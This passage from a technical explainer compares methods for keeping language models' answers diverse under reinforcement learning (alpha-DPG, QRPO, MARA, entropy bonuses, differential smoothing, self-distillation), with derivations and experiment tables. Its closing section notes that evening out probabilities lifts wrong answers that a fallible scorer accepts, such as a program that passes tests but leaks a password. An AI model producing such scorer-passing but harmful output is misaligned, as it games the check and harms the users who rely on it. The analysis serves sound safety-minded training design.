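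### Filtering samples from the reference policy

Rejection sampling draws from the reference policy until a response passes the check, which gives exact samples from the truncated reference distribution without any training. It takes 1/A draws on average, or about three in the three-answer example, where A is 0.321. When A is 0.001, the average is 1,000 draws, and a 99% chance of at least one passing response requires about 4,600.

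Filtering a trained model's responses takes fewer draws, but it samples from the trained policy conditioned on acceptability, which may be much narrower than the truncated reference distribution. A developer can correct for this by keeping each acceptable response with probability π_ref(y)/(C·π(y)), where C is the largest value of π_ref(y)/π(y) among acceptable responses. The corrected procedure takes C/A draws on average. For the narrowed policy in the log-ratio test example, C is 1,000, so exact sampling takes about 3,100 draws, a thousand times as many as sampling from the reference policy.

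To avoid paying this cost for every response, a developer can collect accepted responses once and fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning of this kind maximizes the average log-probability of the accepted responses. The forward KL from the truncated distribution is

KL(π_trunc‖π) = Σ π_trunc(y) log π_trunc(y) − Σ π_trunc(y) log π(y),

and only the second sum depends on π. Accepted reference samples are samples from π_trunc, so maximizing their average log-probability minimizes this divergence.

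Kruszewski and colleagues point out that all the samples come from the original model, which may fail most of the time, and that a finite pool can lead to overfitting. In a pool of 100 accepted responses to the three-answer prompt, the rare kind has a 73% chance of being absent. If it appears once, the model trains on three times as much of it as it should.

The pool can also distort the balance between prompts. With 100 draws per prompt, a prompt with acceptance rate A = 0.5 contributes about 50 training examples and one with A = 0.01 contributes about one. To minimize the average forward KL over prompts, the developer has to weight each example by 1/A or keep the same number of examples for every prompt.

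### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues draw their training samples from the current policy instead, which succeeds more often as it improves. Their method, α-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient), uses the truncated reference distribution as an explicit target. It weights each sampled response by

w(y) = (π_trunc(y)/π(y))^(1−α).

Here α is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the strength of typicality bias. An unacceptable response has zero probability under the target, so its weight is zero. An acceptable response has a weight above one if the policy gives it too little probability, and below one if too much. When the policy matches the target, every acceptable response has a weight of one, which is what the constant-log-ratio test checks.

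The table gives the weights for the narrowed policy in the three-answer example.

| Kind of answer | Current probability | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.985 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Less common | 0.005 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.00 |
| Rare | 0.000001 | 3,115 | 56 | 2.2 | 1.01 |

At α = 0 the method minimizes the forward KL. Near α = 1 all acceptable responses have almost the same weight, and the method becomes ordinary policy gradient on a right-or-wrong reward with no penalty.

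Each training step samples four responses to each problem from π, and the verifier checks them. The code then estimates the acceptance rate A, which is used to compute π_trunc(y) = π_ref(y)/A. Because the samples come from π, the estimate is the average of π_ref(y)/π(y) over the four responses, counting unacceptable ones as zero. The code raises any estimate below 0.0001 to that value. It then computes w(y) − 1, caps it at 10, subtracts the average of the other three responses' values, and uses the result as the advantage in a policy gradient update. Estimating A beforehand from 128 reference samples brought no clear benefit.

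Without the cap, a single rare response with a weight in the thousands would dominate an update, and training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower. Large weights help only if the policy still produces the response. In the table, the rare kind appears once in a million samples, so α-DPG is better at preventing the loss of rare responses than at reversing it.

The change from forward to reverse KL follows from an identity that Kruszewski and colleagues prove for α between 0 and 1. If the policy gives acceptable responses with probability μ, and π_acc is the policy conditioned on acceptability, then

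D_α(π, π_trunc) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D_α(π_acc, π_trunc).

The first term depends only on accuracy, while the second also depends on the mix of acceptable responses. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit whenever the policy makes mistakes, but the second normally stays finite. In this limit, the more accurate of two policies is closer, and the mix matters only when their accuracies are equal.

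Their example has three responses, of which the first and third are acceptable and equally likely under the target.

| Policy | Divergence as α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

The balanced but error-prone first policy is the closest to the target at α near 0 and the furthest at 0.9.

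### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 problems known to be solvable, holding out 200 of them for testing. They trained a model with each method for 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step, and then sampled 256 proofs for every test problem.

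In the table, GRPO has no KL penalty unless a β is given. "Pass@k training" optimizes coverage directly, and the unlikeliness reward favours correct proofs to which the current model assigns low probability. The last column gives the entropy of the premises, which are the earlier results that the proofs cite.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
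| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |

The GRPO model was much better than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model overtook it at about 16 attempts and solved 11 more problems within 256. The GRPO model's proofs also drew on fewer results, with an entropy equal to that of about 13 equally common premises, compared with 63 for the starting model and 48 for α-DPG at α = 0.25. On one test problem that the researchers examined more closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

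The researchers also grouped the problems by how often a model solved them. After GRPO, and after α-DPG at α = 0.999, many medium and hard problems became easy, but some that the starting model could solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25 or a strong KL penalty, fewer problems became easier and only three became unsolvable.

The test set has 200 problems, so half a percentage point is one problem. Coverage is best at α = 0.25, which covers 15 more problems than GRPO, but only four more than the starting model and three more than GRPO with a strong penalty (β = 0.1). The strong penalty is a simple alternative that achieves most of the benefit.

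None of these models is close to the truncated distribution, which would solve every problem on the first attempt if the starting model could solve it at all. The exact optimum at β = 0.1 would come close, succeeding 99.9% of the time on a problem that the starting model solves 5% of the time. The trained model's pass@1 is only 60.7%, which suggests that the strong penalty preserved coverage mainly by keeping the model near its starting point.

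Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one starting model. They also leave open whether α matters because it changes the path of training or because it changes the best policy the network can represent. They suggest raising α gradually during training to test this. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter.

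### Regression with a known constant

The methods above need an estimate of A or a pool of accepted samples. Matrenok and colleagues take another route in Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, which starts from a rearrangement of the formula for the optimum:

β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

If Z were known, a developer could fit the left-hand side to the right-hand side by ordinary regression, using responses from any source. Estimating Z from samples is usually impractical because rare high rewards dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

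Replacing each score with its quantile under the reference policy solves this problem. If scores vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt. For a reward f(t) that depends only on the quantile t,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt.

With f(t) = t, the reward that the researchers used, this is β(exp(1/β) − 1).

A step at the top fraction q has f(t) = 0 for t below 1 − q and f(t) = Δ above it. The lower part of the integral contributes 1 − q and the upper part q·exp(Δ/β), so

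Z = (1 − q) + q·exp(Δ/β).

This is the constant from the original derivation with A = q, but the developer doesn't need to estimate q, having chosen it. The regression target for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is Δ/β − log Z for every accepted response and −log Z for every rejected one. With q = 0.15, Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, these are 1.86 and −3.14, so training should make accepted responses 6.4 times as likely and rejected ones 23 times less likely.

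Regression has an advantage when the policy has almost stopped producing an acceptable response, because the loss still pulls that response's probability back towards the target as long as the response is in the training data. The pull is weak at small β, though, because the loss squares an error that contains a factor of β. An acceptable response ten times less likely than it should be adds 0.21 to the loss at β = 0.2 but only 0.000005 at β = 0.001, where a rejected response that still has its reference probability adds about 1.

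A step reward also needs more accurate quantile estimates than a graded reward does. Matrenok and colleagues estimated quantiles from 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. With three reference responses, a new response clears a threshold of 0.85 only if it scores at least as high as all three. A median response passes one time in eight. Overall, a quarter of responses from the reference model pass instead of 15%, so the supposedly known constant is wrong.

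An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on LeetCode problems before training, 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, 30.2% after DPO, and 32.7% after training with the graded reward. The method also did well on chat benchmarks, with its best results at β = 0.0003. At that β, its exact optimum is roughly the same as best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1, or about 3,300 samples. This distribution is much narrower than the one produced by a step at the top 15%. The researchers did not test a step or measure diversity.

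### Making acceptable responses equally likely

Even perfect training towards the truncated distribution leaves the common kind of answer in the three-answer example with 93.5% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues change this target with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the mode anchoring that gave a nearly even split in some runs of the "1 or 2" experiment. As before, z is the acceptable response with the highest reference probability, and every acceptable response y earns r̄(y) = r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). Other responses keep their original rewards. For an acceptable response, the exponential tilt then gives a weight of

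π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

The reference probability of y cancels, so all acceptable responses have the same probability at the optimum, even if their original rewards differed. In the three-answer example, each kind gets one third, again counting a kind as a single response. Leakage is also lower than under the ordinary step reward (0.5% instead of 1.4% at β = 0.2 and Δ = 1), because the other acceptable responses rise to the anchor's weight.

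An even distribution over complete responses can be an uneven mix of ideas. If one idea has 10 acceptable wordings and another has 1,000, the even distribution puts about 99% of its probability on the second idea. It also tends to favour long responses, because there are usually many more acceptable long texts than short ones.

In practice the algorithm takes z from the current batch, so the anchor changes during training. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on open-ended chat by adding MARA to RLOO, a policy gradient method similar to GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts with a learned reward model and the batch-percentile threshold described earlier. For evaluation, the trained models generated ten responses to each prompt in a separate set, and a different reward model scored them.

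| Model | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

N-gram diversity measures variety in short word sequences, and semantic diversity measures how far apart the responses' embeddings are. "Distinct kinds" estimates how many different ideas the ten responses contain.

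MARA increased the variety of wording and achieved higher test rewards than either baseline, but every method, including MARA, reduced semantic diversity. The number of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so on this measure the reverse-KL version is indistinguishable from the untrained model, and only the forward-KL version is likely to have improved on it.

A test on drug design gave a similar result. With 10,000 reward evaluations, adding MARA to an established algorithm raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from about 6,570 to 6,830 on one task, but did not improve two measures of structural diversity. Both experiments are consistent with MARA evening out probabilities between strings regardless of their meaning.

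### Entropy bonuses and differential smoothing

A more common way to encourage variety is to add an entropy bonus, η·H(π), to the objective. Writing out the KL penalty and the entropy gives

E_π[r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (β + η) log π(y)],

which has its maximum at

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. The exponent on π_ref is below one, so the bonus flattens the reference policy, while typicality bias sharpens it. If the bonus and the bias have equal weights, they cancel, and the optimum is that of the unbiased reward with a KL coefficient of β + η.

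| Bonus | Exponent | Common | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| η = β | 1/2 | 76.0% | 19.6% | 4.4% |
| η = 3β | 1/4 | 57.2% | 29.1% | 13.7% |

These shares are among the acceptable answers only. The bonus evens out probability across all answers, including wrong ones, which can increase leakage because there are usually many more wrong answers. If the reference model's remaining probability of 0.679 is spread evenly over 679 wrong answers and Δ = 1, leakage is 17% with β = η = 0.1, compared with 1.4% with β = 0.2 and no bonus.

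Experiments show the same trade-off. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added an entropy bonus to GRPO on four tasks and compared its effect with the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
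| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so they cannot establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if the bonus helped only on tasks with room for more variety.

Differential smoothing avoids flattening the mistakes by treating correct and incorrect responses differently. Gai and colleagues subtract γ₁ log π_ref(y) from the reward of a correct response and add γ₂ log π_ref(y) to that of an incorrect one, where γ₁ and γ₂ are zero or positive. Putting these rewards into the exponential tilt gives

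π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−γ₁/β) · exp(Δ/β) if y is correct,

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+γ₂/β) if it is not.

Setting γ₁ = β makes all correct responses equally likely, as in MARA, and a larger value makes rare ones more likely than common ones. With β = 0.2 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1, the correct answers in the example have the same shares as with an entropy bonus of η = β, but leakage is only 0.02%. In their code, Gai and colleagues replace π_ref with the model that generated the batch and add the terms to GRPO's advantages, so these exponents describe the idea more accurately than they describe the algorithm.

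The paper's explanation of diversity collapse is weaker than its method. The first of its two causes, "reinforcement bias", is that a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it had before. But this multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, as in the exact optimum, so the ratios between them don't change. The second cause is real. When the reward comes from a finite sample, common correct responses are more likely to be in it. The paper also states a theorem that differential smoothing can match or beat an entropy bonus on both accuracy and diversity at the same distance from the reference policy. However, the inequality for diversity, as printed, is reversed under the paper's own definition.

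The empirical results are more persuasive. Differential smoothing raised pass@k on Countdown by about 4% at every k. On five mathematics benchmarks, it improved pass@1 by 0.2% to 2.9% over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%. Gai and colleagues also used many more samples to compare both methods with the model before training, and the table gives the changes in pass@k.

| k | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
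|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell behind the original model between 2,048 and 3,072 samples, while differential smoothing stayed ahead of the original model throughout. In the middle of the range, GRPO was slightly better than differential smoothing. GRPO fell behind much later than in the Lean experiment, which shows that the number of samples needed to reveal lost coverage depends heavily on the task and the model.

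### Self-distillation moves the target the other way

On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as student and teacher. The student answers a question, and the teacher's prompt contains that question plus a demonstration, which is a correct answer to it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. This gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole response, but it does not treat all correct responses alike.

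Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum for a fixed teacher and an added KL penalty of weight β:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(E_d[log(π_ref(y|d)/π_ref(y))] / (1 + β)).

The variable d is a demonstration, and π_ref(y|d) is the probability the teacher gives response y after seeing d. A response gains if demonstrations make it more likely on average. Two correct responses keep their reference ratio only if the demonstrations support both equally, whereas under a right-or-wrong reward they always keep it.

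For example, suppose a model uses two correct methods 60% and 40% of the time, and demonstrations come in the same proportions. If the teacher copies the demonstrated method 99% of the time, the optimum with no added penalty uses the more common method 71% of the time. A second round with demonstrations from the new model raises this to 88%. If the teacher copies the demonstrated method only 80% of the time, the first round instead lowers the more common method's share from 60% to 57%. Whether the mix narrows therefore depends on how closely the teacher follows its demonstration.

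Self-distillation reduced diversity in these experiments. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.7% on the first attempt after self-distillation and 71.9% after GRPO, but within 16 attempts it reached 78.7% after self-distillation and 83.6% after GRPO. Olmo-3-7B averaged 69.1% on the first attempt after self-distillation and 62.0% after GRPO, but within 16 attempts it reached 75.5% after self-distillation and 84.0% after GRPO.

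Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained models to find paths through graphs in which each route passes through words of one category, such as birds or fruits, so the number of categories a model used measured how many strategies it explored. Models trained with self-distillation explored the fewest, and more varied demonstrations from other models did not help. Adding a bonus to GRPO for responses that used different categories from others in the group increased variety considerably. Unlike MARA and entropy bonuses, which cannot distinguish different routes from different strings, this bonus specifically rewards different routes, but it requires a way to tell which responses differ in strategy.

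The theory assumes a fixed teacher, but the teacher in these experiments was a running average of the student. The results also cover only teachers given a correct answer. A teacher given an error message about the student's attempt might behave differently.

### The cost of lifting rare responses

A more even target makes rare correct responses more likely, but also rare mistakes that the scorer wrongly accepts. Suppose the scorer in the three-answer example also accepts seven wrong answers, each with a reference probability of one in a million. The table shows the result with no leakage, meaning that the policy gives only accepted answers.

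| Target | Share of wrong answers | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated reference distribution | 0.002% | 3.1 |
| Exponent of one half on π_ref | 1% | 1,400 |
| Equal probabilities | 70% | 100,000 |

Under the even distribution, all ten accepted answers have a probability of one tenth, and seven of them are wrong.

The last column shows how each target affects the quantilizer's cap of 1/A. An even target multiplies a response's probability by more the rarer the response was under the reference policy, so no single cap holds for every response. For example, a program that passes its tests but leaks a password becomes as likely as any other passing program, even if the reference policy almost never produced it.

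A developer could compromise by replacing π_ref(y) in MARA's reward with the larger of π_ref(y) and a constant floor ε. Accepted responses above the floor would be equally likely, and those below it would keep their reference proportions to one another. With ε = 0.001 in the example, the three right answers share the probability almost equally, the wrong answers make up 0.2% of responses, and no multiplier exceeds about 330. For long texts, each response is very improbable, so the developer would have to set the floor relative to the anchor's probability.

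How far to flatten the distribution depends mainly on how reliable the check is. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, so making unusual proofs more common carries little risk. A learned reward model can make many more mistakes, and it has had the least training on unusual responses.
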